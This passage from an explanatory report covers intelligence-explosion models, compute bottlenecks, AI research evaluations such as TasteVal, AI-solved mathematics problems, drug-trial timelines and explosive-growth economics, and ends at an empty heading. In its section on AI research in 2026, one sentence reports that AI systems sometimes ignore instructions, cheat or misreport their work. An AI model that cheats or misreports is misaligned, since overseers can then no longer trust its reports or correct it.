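The two methods therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Both also measure research effort imperfectly. One counts only language papers, which leaves out relevant work in other fields. For example, many language models use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network, and that idea owed much to computer vision research. The other method counts only OpenAI's staff, which leaves out academic research. Ho and Whitfill think including academia might raise r, since academic research has probably grown more slowly than the companies have.

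The estimates could also be too high because software improved while companies were rapidly buying more chips, and some improvements work well only at large scale. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the network design behind most language models, which brings large gains with a lot of computing power but relatively small gains with little. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers might not have found such improvements or benefited from them.

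The estimates also leave out several things an AI workforce would need. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even today's pace of progress after 2028. AI systems can generate their own training data in mathematics and coding, where computers can check answers quickly, but in biology they may have to wait for experiments. Some research tasks may remain hard to automate. Training a leading model can take three months or more, which is longer than the third doubling in the first series.

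### Why growth need not reach infinity

Ord explains how such delays affect the curve, starting from the simplified equation dA/dt = kA^p, where p = 1 + λ − β. If p is above 1, A becomes infinite at a finite date. This singularity results from making dA/dt proportional to a power of A, and other equations can give faster-than-exponential growth without one.

To find out whether an equation has a singularity, add up the time A takes to climb through every level. If A gains f(A) a year, a small gain dA takes dA/f(A) years, so the whole climb from A₀ to infinity takes

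t* = ∫ dA / f(A)

This total time is finite when f(A) is A^p with p above 1. When f(A) is A ln A, it grows like ln(ln A), which rises very slowly but without limit. A then grows as a double exponential, as in Kurzweil's equation for computing. Such growth is rare among continuous equations of this kind, because a slightly faster-growing f(A) produces a singularity.

It becomes much more common once the model includes the time that each round of improvement takes. AI systems improve in steps, because someone has to design, train and test a new version before it can help build the next. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. If every round takes the same time, the equation becomes

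A(next) = A + f(A)

Suppose f(A) = A² and A starts at 1. The continuous equation reaches infinity after one unit of time. If each round takes one unit, A instead goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. This growth is double exponential, but only a finite number of rounds fit before any date and each adds a finite amount, so A can't become infinite.

A singularity therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described how this could happen. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and AI systems running on those computers take over the research. After the first doubling, they think twice as fast and finish the next one in a year. The one after that takes six months, and so on:

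2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

For A to have a singularity, the rounds have to shorten quickly enough. If they took 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their lengths would approach zero, but the total time would still grow without limit. Ord's theorem states that A has a singularity only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains in A add up to infinity. Adding just 1 to A each round satisfies the condition on gains, but even enormous gains cannot make up for rounds that shorten too slowly.

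Solomonoff's series also leaves out the growing difficulty of improving chips. Even without that problem, the generation time probably has a minimum. Ord notes that AI systems might redesign the software around a model in seconds, but redesigning how a model is trained takes months, and replacing today's chip-printing machines could take decades. The software around a model is only a small part of the system, so redesigning it would probably soon stop producing improvements unless training and chip-making also advanced.

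Suppose no doubling in Solomonoff's series can take less than a month. The first five doublings then take 46.5 months, and each later one takes a month. Computer speed no longer becomes infinite at four years, as it did in the original series, but after five years computers are still 262,000 times as fast as at the start. Progress could therefore be dangerously fast even if it can't become infinite.

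Ord expects an intelligence explosion to begin with exponential progress at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth is exponential again, but much faster than at the start. Growth finally slows as A approaches a ceiling, as it does at the end of an S-curve.

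Ord thinks progress could stop well below the limit of intelligence itself, for example at the best performance possible with silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that software could become between a million and 10 quadrillion times more efficient after full automation. The effective computing power used in training has recently grown about tenfold a year, so on that assumption, software improvements alone could produce the equivalent of 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace.

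A millionfold improvement is about 20 doublings. In the series with r = 1.39, the twentieth would take 19 hours, which is hard to believe when a training run takes months, even if one run can bring several doublings. Tom Davidson, who wrote that Forethought study with Tom Houlden, expects a slower explosion. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, he thinks it would most likely fit three years of AI progress into one year, and could fit as many as ten.

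### Does scarce computing power stop the loop?

AI systems that do AI research would need computers to run experiments as well as to run themselves. Better software could allow many more of these systems to run on the same number of chips, much as a laboratory might hire thousands of scientists without buying any equipment.

If the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1, extra researchers still help, but their contribution shrinks. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research output and researchers for one-third. If only the number of researchers grows, r falls to a third of its value. The estimates of 1.89, 1.26 and 1.2 become about 0.63, 0.42 and 0.4, all well below the threshold.

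If the elasticity is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps research output. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a case equivalent to an elasticity of about 0.83. In that case, even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast, fitting a year of progress into 12 days. That pace could not last, because ideas would keep getting harder to find while research output stayed at its cap.

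Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their two models gave opposite results. In one, AI companies can easily replace computing power with researchers. In the other, which assumes that useful experiments must grow with the largest training runs, the two can hardly replace each other.

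The disagreement is about how large an experiment has to be. Defenders of the intelligence explosion argue that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If doubling A doubles both the number of researchers and the number of experiments, neither becomes scarce, and the condition is again that r must be above 1. But if an experiment is informative only when it uses at least a hundredth of the computing power of the largest training run, a company with a fixed number of chips could run no more experiments than before, however efficient its software became.

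Researchers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones, but the transformer's main advantage would have been easy to miss in small experiments. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much each group discovers. They also propose testing whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, although a full test would need as much computing power as a leading company uses to train a model.

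### Efficiency and capability

Counting AI researchers also assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) calls this implausible because it means that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of research each unit of computing power produces on those tasks.

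In this model, a software explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people become the bottleneck. With Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61 between tasks, unlimited AI labour would raise research output at most about sixfold if AI could do half the tasks, and about 370-fold if it could do 90% of them. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same AI workforce over more tasks.

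Each of the two kinds of progress has its own r, and both values must be above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli gets 1.07 by dividing its growth rate of 92% a year by the 86% growth rate of research staff, both compounded continuously.

To estimate the return on capability, Tadepalli uses the time horizons measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with 50% success, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Since 2023 the longest horizon has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still needs people. After removing the part of this progress due to extra computing power, he gets a return of 3.45.

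Efficiency is therefore the more likely obstacle, though it does narrowly meet the condition. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible ranges and found that both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The result depends most on how fast efficiency improves. None of the combinations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

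The model counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers, not what they need for experiments, so it can't settle Whitfill and Wu's question. Even if the computing power needed for experiments were no obstacle, current data cannot show whether an explosion would happen.

### How well AI does AI research in 2026

AI systems already do much of the work inside the companies that build them. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only broad human supervision rose from 1% to 26%. These figures measure how quickly automation is spreading, but not how much faster research has become. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains are still too small to start an explosion, though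 newer systems are probably getting close.

If computing power for experiments is scarce, the ability to choose good ones becomes more valuable. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this ability on eight open-ended AI research problems. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code, so coding skill would not affect the comparison. Each attempt had 40 hours on one H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each problem set the standard.

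The experts needed 2.3 times as much computing power as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to match the final result of whichever side did worse (95% range: 1.15 to 4.37). The model's runs cost $282 on average, and the experts' cost $9,123. Among leading models, this advantage in computing power has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

The final scores show no such acceleration. Measured as a multiple of the experts' score, they have doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023. Both trends can hold because improvements get harder towards the end of a run, so a model that does slightly better overall may pass the experts' final score many hours earlier. Saving those hours is valuable to a company short of chips, but it does not show that AI is finding much better solutions.

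Jaffe and Sherburn also used an AI model to look for new ideas in 540 of the solutions that models submitted. They found no component that was new to the research literature, either in these solutions or in about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. But the human experts' solutions had no such components either, so the test may not have required them. Models also judged results less carefully than the best experts, who measured how much scores varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that.

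The problems suited AI unusually well because every solution got a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four of them, the advantage of the two models they tested roughly halved, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. When they put their three-month doubling time into an existing forecast, the AI Futures Model, the estimated chance that better choice of experiments alone would cause a singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. That calculation assumes that progress on a single chip carries over to companies running vast numbers of chips.

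AI does less well on some research inside AI companies. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 fails to solve some of the company's own debugging problems, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. AI systems also sometimes ignore instructions, cheat or misreport what they have done, so people still have to step in. Systems with high benchmark scores do not always make real work more productive.

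Forecasters still disagree widely. Buntz reports in *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement will set* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. Patel also expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*.

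Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who co-founded the automation company Mechanize, have argued that human-level AI is much further off. Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* describes their view that it would arrive in 2045 or later and that an intelligence explosion was implausible.

Erdil and Besiroglu doubted the software loop but still thought the world economy would eventually double every year or two. 80,000 Hours describes a split among forecasters more generally. One group expects better algorithms to cause an explosion within 3 to 12 months, while the other expects growth to build over 5 to 20 years as chips and robots multiply.

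## A century of progress in a decade, with mathematics and medicine as tests

A new medicine or a better battery requires research in its own field, not just better AI software. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI systems would do enough research across fields to bring a century of progress in a decade. Their argument depends on a vast increase in research, and on that increase speeding up progress in fields outside AI. It does not require an intelligence explosion, since the conservative version assumes that AI systems never set off a self-sustaining loop of software improvement.

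### How much research a century takes

MacAskill and Moorhouse start from Jones's equation with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, in which research effort, S, has to grow by 4% a year to raise productivity by 1.25% a year. They calculate the effort needed for ten times the pace in two steps. Raising growth tenfold at once requires S^0.75 to rise tenfold, so effort must jump by a factor of

10^(1/0.75) = 21.5

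Growth would then fall back as ideas became harder to find. To prevent that, effort must also keep growing at ten times its usual rate, or 40% a year, which over a decade multiplies it by

1.4^10 = 28.9

Together the two steps require effort to rise about 620-fold. Nobody could hire or build 20 times as many researchers overnight, so MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a steady increase from the present level. They find that effort would then have to double roughly every year, a thousandfold rise in all. Their figure matches a calculation in yearly steps, but if growth is continuous, effort would have to rise about 2,700-fold.

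The supply they expect is far larger. They start from the point at which AI systems add as much to research as a doubling of the number of human researchers would. In their conservative case, power shortages have already stopped training runs from growing. Over the next ten years, the computing power for running AI systems doubles annually, a thousandfold rise, and the systems become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, a 10,000-fold rise. Companies can use both gains to run more AI researchers, so research effort rises ten-million-fold. (One passage in the paper has ten billion, but the figures in its table multiply to ten million.)

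By their calculation, productivity would then rise about 50-fold in the decade, which is worth more than 300 years of ordinary progress. In continuous time the equation has the solution

A^β = 1 + 0.0125 × β × (the sum of S^λ over the ten years)

where technology, A, and effort, S, both start at 1. This gives a 33-fold rise, or 280 years. The table shows how both results change if β is half or twice the usual estimate.

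| β | Rise in effort needed for a century in a decade | Years of progress from a ten-million-fold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 530-fold | 510 |
| 2.4 | 2,700-fold | 280 |
| 4.8 | 100,000-fold | 150 |

The conclusion holds even if the estimate of β is far too low. A ten-million-fold rise in effort would bring less than a century of progress only if β were above about 7.6, more than three times the estimate. The value of λ is a bigger worry. American research effort grew only 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, so the historical record cannot show whether λ would stay at 0.75 while effort grew ten-million-fold.

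A note in the paper, which credits the economist Phil Trammell, explores this possibility. Researchers might first do all the work they can in parallel. Eventually little would remain except experiments that must be done in sequence, and extra researchers could add almost nothing. Growth would then rise only with the logarithm of effort. In the note's example, a ten-million-fold increase in effort raises productivity growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, but growth reaches that rate only at the end of the decade. If effort climbs steadily, the decade produces about 70 years of progress, even with no fishing-out effect to slow it.

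### When laboratories do not keep up

Research also needs laboratories. If their number stays fixed, thinking must grow about 7,400-fold instead of 620-fold, calculated by the same two-step method using the version of the model that includes physical inputs. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for 10,000-fold, which is still far below the supply they expect.

In that version, the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1. In the next table, β stays at 2.4, thinking grows ten-million-fold, and only σ changes.

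| Assumption about laboratories | Years of progress in the decade |
|---|---|
| Research needs only thinking | 280 |
| Fixed number of laboratories, σ = 1 | 170 |
| Fixed number of laboratories, σ = 0.9 | 110 |
| Fixed number of laboratories, σ = 0.5 | 18 |
| Laboratories double every year, σ = 0.5 | 110 |

At σ = 0.5, fixed laboratories limit total research effort to 3.3 times its starting level, and progress does not double. Doubling the laboratories every year restores a century of progress in a decade, but the forecast then depends on robots and construction as much as on software. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not measure σ. Whitfill and Wu tried to, for AI research alone, and got two opposite answers.

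MacAskill and Moorhouse also reply that a century of progress is an average across fields, so it could happen even if medicine and particle physics did not advance, provided that mathematics, computer science and computational biology advanced fast enough. This is harder to achieve if progress is measured by productivity. Health care makes up nearly a fifth of the American economy. If its productivity did not improve at all, productivity in the rest of the economy would have to grow by about 15% a year to keep the average at 12.5%. Mathematics, however fast it advanced, would add to productivity only through the industries that use it.

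Still, mathematics is a good place to look for the speed-up itself, because progress doesn't have to wait for laboratory experiments and computers can check the results.

### Five old problems in five weeks

In October and November 2026, AI systems settled a series of problems that mathematicians and computer scientists had worked on for decades.

On 26 October OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge formulated in 1991. The idea behind the conjecture is that waves cannot stay extremely focused for long. According to Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026), OpenAI's model produced the proof on 18 October. A day later there was a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof.

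The result also proves the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. In 1917 Sōichi Kakeya asked how small an area a needle can sweep while turning to point in every direction. Quanta Magazine's *‘Once in a Century’ Proof Settles Math’s Kakeya Conjecture* (2025) explains that the answer for an infinitely thin needle is zero. The harder version, which goes back to Charles Fefferman's work in 1971, is about how quickly the swept space shrinks as a needle with some thickness gets thinner.

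On the same day, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, in which the task is to find out whether any set of yes-or-no choices meets every condition in a long list, where each condition involves three of the choices. With n choices there are 2^n combinations to try. About 25 years ago, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that the running time of any method must grow exponentially with n, and hundreds of later papers relied on this. The running time of the new algorithms grows more slowly than that, but still faster than any fixed power of n.

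On 23 November both companies released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* illustrates it with a square table of four numbers, a and b above c and d. Its determinant is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. For a table with 13 rows and columns, each formula has more than six billion terms. The determinant has a well-known shortcut, and Valiant conjectured that the permanent has none. The proofs show that no method based on addition and multiplication can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the table's size.

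Three days earlier, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 statement about how prime numbers are distributed. Not Boring's *Weekly Dose of Optimism #221* reports that he developed the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, over six weeks with an unreleased version of Claude.

| Problem | Open since | Years open |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential Time Hypothesis (refuted) | about 2001 | 25 |
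| Local smoothing | 1991 | 35 |
| VP ≠ VNP | 1979 | 47 |
| Exponent of matrix multiplication | 1969 | 57 |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | 167 |

### How the proofs were checked

Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the steps and assumptions before it. Lean itself could contain mistakes, so Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP also went through separately written checking programs, three in all according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). For the Riemann hypothesis, dozens of volunteers ran the proof's code through several checkers, and two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the result within a day.

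A checker cannot verify that the statement in the code is the one people care about. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that the Lean version of the proof against the Exponential Time Hypothesis establishes a slightly weaker time limit than the paper, though still strong enough to refute the hypothesis. There was a larger mismatch in OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, which it released on 8 September. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the paper with the code and found two different arguments. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two.

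The statement of a famous problem is usually short enough for experts to inspect even when the proof is not, so it is reasonable to trust the result before anybody has read the proof. According to Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos que afectarían* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson now assumes that a proof from these companies is correct unless he hears otherwise, because they supply Lean certificates.

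The speed of checking affects the pace of research as well as trust in the results. In mathematics, an AI system can try an argument, learn within hours whether it works, and build on it the next day, while few other sciences offer comparably fast feedback.

### Can anyone measure "decades in weeks"?

Tom Gur, a computer scientist at Cambridge, described the proofs of VP ≠ VNP as decades of mathematical work done in days, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*. His reaction is natural, but the speedup is hard to quantify.

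Adding up the ages of the problems does not measure years of progress, because the problems were open at the same time. The five in the table, which AI systems settled in less than five weeks, have a combined age of 331 years. But the combined age of a hundred open problems grows by a hundred years every year, whether or not anyone works on them.

The age of a problem also overstates how much longer people would have needed. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019, and Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025. Scientific American describes a similar case, the soficity problem about infinite groups, which OpenAI's model solved in the summer. The mathematician Fournier-Facio pointed to two recent papers as evidence that people had been making progress on that problem.

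Successes also attract more attention than failures. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, describes how OpenAI gave its model a batch of open problems and it solved ten. We would need to know how many it failed to solve to estimate a rate of progress from this. The post also reports that once people knew of the soficity result, they got older models to produce it too. Part of the burst therefore came from a backlog of problems that models could already solve but nobody had asked them to, and that backlog will run out.

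The seven Millennium Prize problems give a fairer test because the Clay Mathematics Institute fixed the list in advance, in 2000. People solved one, the Poincaré conjecture, in the 25 years to 2025. AI systems solved two in 2026, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, which is a fifty-fold increase in the annual rate. That figure rests on only three solutions, so the true one could easily be several times higher or lower. Even so, a tenfold speed-up, enough for a century of progress in a decade, looks well within reach for this kind of mathematics. "Decades in weeks" would take much more, since fitting 20 years into four weeks is a 260-fold speed-up.

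The cost has fallen even more than the time. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000, about what a mathematician earns in a few days. On 6 October the company released 722 more manuscripts, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*.

But besides solving problems, mathematicians want to know why a statement is true, and they often value a proof for the methods it introduces. Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, complained that one AI-written paper in his field buried its main idea and that the Lean version gave him no understanding. The Riemann proof exists only as code. *Un matematician celebru este uluit de descoperirile recente făcute cu AI* reports that it could take years to understand the new proofs fully.

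If progress means what people understand, reading has become the bottleneck. If a major theorem used to take ten years to prove and two more for the field to absorb, instant proofs would make the whole process only six times as fast. Impagliazzo, in an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), expected people to be left with verifying and explaining, perhaps only until the following year. AI systems may also be able to use one another's results without waiting for human readers. Root.cz reports that many of the November results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors (arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions), so the models may already be producing general methods as well as single answers.

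### Matrix multiplication reaches its limit

The fourth problem in the table is unusual because its solution ended a line of progress for good. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and multiplying matrices is the main calculation in neural networks. The school method for two tables with n rows and n columns takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply tables of two rows and two columns with seven multiplications instead of eight. Large tables can be cut into blocks and the trick applied again and again, which lowers the exponent from 3 to

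log₂ 7 = 2.81

Over the following decades, researchers lowered the exponent to about 2.37. Many expected it to reach 2, which is the lowest conceivable value because the answer alone contains n² numbers. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. The proof gives a faster method and shows that no method can have a lower exponent.

Proving such a lower bound is much harder than finding an improvement, because the proof has to cover every possible method. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) illustrates the difference with the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. Keld Helsgaun found the best route in March 2003, but proving that no shorter one existed took another 14 months and the equivalent of about 85 years of work by one computer.

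Now that the limit is known, we can calculate how far human researchers had come. They had covered 0.63 of the 0.75 between 3 and 2.25, or 84%. Nobody could have calculated that percentage a year earlier. If the expected limit had been 2, the same work would have looked 63% complete.

By contrast, the Exponential Time Hypothesis turned out to be false. Researchers had treated it as a ceiling on what algorithms can do, largely because nobody had got past it. A long run of failures is therefore weak evidence of a limit, while a proof is conclusive. But a proof covers only the limit it describes. The 9/4 limit applies to the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply very large matrices. It doesn't rule out faster chips or networks that need fewer multiplications, and it doesn't limit AI in general.

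The new exponent will also change practical computing very little. For a matrix with 10,000 rows and columns, going from n^2.37 to n^2.25 would reduce the work about threefold if the constant multiplier, which these formulas leave out, stayed the same. But the methods with the lowest exponents have had multipliers so large that they are slower than simpler methods on any matrix a computer could hold. Programmers use the school method or occasionally Strassen's. AI chips have circuits built for the school method, and rearranging the data for another method can take more time than that method saves. Root.cz says the new method could benefit AI and supercomputing, depending on how well it runs on real hardware.

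OpenAI published a similar pair of results for the fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves and is essential to mobile phones and medical scanners. One result reduces the number of steps from about n log n to n√(log n), and the other proves a matching lower bound for one standard type of circuit. For a million data points, that is about 4.5 times fewer steps, again before any change in the constant. The classic method, in use for more than 60 years, was already within a small factor of the best possible.

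### Amodei's compressed century

The best-known forecast for biology comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that powerful AI would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years, which he called the "compressed 21st century". The forecast includes preventing or treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers, according to McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress*.

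Amodei arrives at roughly the same tenfold speed-up as MacAskill and Moorhouse, but he reasons from past discoveries in biology rather than the number of researchers. He argues that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or changing living things. A lack of good ideas seems to delay these discoveries more than the need for experiments does. A few people make a disproportionate share of them, which points to skill rather than luck. Many could also have been made earlier. Biologists have known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

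The CRISPR example is persuasive, but partly because of hindsight. Biologists in the 1980s knew of many curiosities in bacteria, and only a few turned out to be useful. An AI system that proposed uses for all of them would still have needed experiments to find out which worked.

Amodei accepts that experiments limit the pace, because cells take days or weeks to grow, animal studies take months, and some discoveries have to wait for others. He is therefore very sceptical about a century of progress in one year, though he is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten. The latter would be at least as fast on average, but it would allow for a delay at the start, before a great many projects run in parallel.

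In a narrow sense, AI has already compressed nearly a century of progress in biology into a year. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratory methods would have needed 80 years to match what it did in one. Medicine did not advance by 80 years as a result, because a protein's shape helps a chemist design a drug but does not show whether the drug will make a patient better.

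### What trials do to the timetable

A new drug typically takes more than ten years to reach patients. Researchers spend several years finding a promising molecule and testing it in cells and animals. Trials in people then begin with a small group to check safety, move to a larger group to find the right dose, and end with hundreds or thousands of patients to measure the benefit. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail.

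New drugs have become much more expensive to develop. Jack Scannell and colleagues found in 2012 that the number of drugs approved per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, an 80-fold fall in all. Research productivity in the whole American economy halved more slowly, every 14 years. The decline in drug approvals per dollar continued even though chemists learned to make and screen molecules thousands of times faster over the same period, so faster discovery alone may help less than expected.

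Suppose a drug takes four years in the laboratory and eight in trials and official review. If AI made discovery instant but trials and review took as long as before, the total would fall from 12 years to eight, which is only 1.5 times faster. The table shows what shorter trials would add.

| Trials and review | Speed-up with instant discovery |
|---|---|
| 8 years | 1.5-fold |
| 4 years | 3-fold |
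| 2.4 years | 5-fold |
| 1.2 years | 10-fold |
| 9 months | 16-fold |

The slowest version of Amodei's forecast, 50 years of progress in ten, is a fivefold speed-up, which leaves 2.4 years for trials. The fastest, 100 years in five, is a twentyfold speed-up, which leaves about seven months.

Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, already shows the imbalance. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target and design the molecule, and had a candidate in about 18 months. More than four years later, in mid-2025, it published the results of a 71-patient trial that tested 12 weeks of treatment. The results were encouraging, but the trial was too small to establish whether the drug works.

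Amodei replies that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. Statistics support him on this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit at the usual standard of evidence, a trial needs roughly

16 / d²

patients in each group, where d is the benefit divided by the normal spread between patients. A weak drug with d = 0.1 requires 1,600 patients per group, and a strong one with d = 0.5 requires 64. A company can recruit 64 patients far sooner, and regulators find a large benefit easier to approve.

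Amodei's main example is the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19, which won approval in nine months, though he thinks two would have been enough. But those vaccines had advantages that most drugs lack. The virus was spreading so fast that within months enough volunteers had caught it to show the difference between vaccine and placebo. Governments also paid for factories before the results came in. A drug meant to prevent dementia or slow ageing may take many years to show any effect, however well it works, unless researchers find an early sign that reliably predicts the later benefit. Amodei names ageing as the case where better models of human biology would matter most.

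The speed-ups in the table apply to a chain of drugs in which each builds on what doctors learned from the last. Drugs that don't depend on one another can go through trials at the same time. If AI supplied a thousand good candidates at once, none would reach patients for eight years under present rules, and then hundreds might arrive together. AI could also raise the number of successes without shortening trials. If nine in ten candidates fail today, testing only those that work would bring ten times as many approvals from the same number of trials.

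How far medicine can advance in a decade therefore depends on how many rounds of patient trials it requires. Amodei expects "a few tries" to be enough. Three rounds would take 24 years at eight years each, but only nine at three years each. Some diseases, such as those caused by a single faulty gene, may need only one or two rounds because doctors already know what to repair. For depression or Alzheimer's disease, where researchers still disagree about the cause, it would be optimistic to expect a few rounds to be enough.

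## An economy in which machines do the work

Better thinking alone does little to speed up clinical trials, farming, transport or construction. If robots and AI systems could do all of this work, a business could enlarge its workforce by buying machines, and their output would pay for more machines. Many economic models predict explosive growth under these conditions. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, define explosive growth as world output more than 30% above its highest level in any earlier year. Comparing with the previous peak excludes a rapid recovery from a disaster.

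### When labour is no longer scarce

Economists often describe output with a formula such as

Y = A K^0.3 L^0.7

Y is output, A is technology, K is capital (buildings, machines and other equipment) and L is labour. If only capital grows, a tenfold increase merely doubles output, because there are too few people to use the equipment. Once machines can supply the labour too, investment can increase K and L together, and ten times the inputs produce ten times the output. Growth then no longer fades as capital builds up. Without any new technology, its yearly rate is

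(share of output invested) × (output per dollar of capital) − (share of capital that wears out)

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use round figures for the United States: investment is 20% of output, each dollar of capital produces $0.40 of output a year, and 5% of capital wears out each year. These figures give growth of 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3% a year, so replacing labour doesn't by itself make growth explosive. For growth to reach 30% with the same investment rate, each dollar of capital would have to produce $1.75 a year, 4.4 times as much as now.

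Erdil and Besiroglu argue that cheap AI workers could achieve this. They assume that a human brain does about 10^15 operations per second, which required roughly $15,000 worth of chips at 2023 prices. In their model, an economy that can add workers at that price and invests 20% of its output grows by 30% a year. If the brain does ten times as many operations, as some estimates suggest, the economy would have to invest its entire output to grow that fast. The calculation also leaves out robot bodies. Industrial robots cost around $100,000 each, and adding that to the price of every worker cuts the model's growth rate to about 7%, though it would be higher if the robots worked around the clock.

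The formula also assumes that labour can easily replace equipment. Growth is fastest when 70% of investment goes into AI workers, which leaves each of them with about $6,400 of other equipment. The average American worker now has about $424,000, on Erdil and Besiroglu's figures. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and equipment, σ, is instead below 1, a lack of equipment limits growth even when AI workers cost nothing. With investment still at 20%, the limit is 8% a year if σ is 0.3 and 22% if σ is 0.5. It exceeds 30% only if σ is above about 0.55. Erdil and Besiroglu cite American estimates on both sides of that value, from 0.45 to 0.87.

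Better technology would raise all these rates. Suppose doubling every input money can buy multiplies output by 2^d. The exponent d is 1 if investment can increase every input, and lower if some, such as land, stay fixed. If the economy also doubles its research spending, output rises by a factor of 2^(d + 0.32), where 0.32 is Bloom and colleagues' figure for the returns to research. Growth accelerates if this factor is more than 2, which requires d to be above 0.68.

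The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) objects that such models are highly sensitive to d, because growth fades if d is slightly below 1 and runs to infinity if it is slightly above. That is true when technology stands still, but the research loop lowers the threshold to 0.68, which leaves considerable room for fixed inputs. The foundation's stronger objection is that returns to research would probably not stay at 0.32 as AI researchers multiplied. If the returns halved, the threshold would rise to 0.84, and if they fell to zero, growth could not accelerate.

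### Robots that build robots

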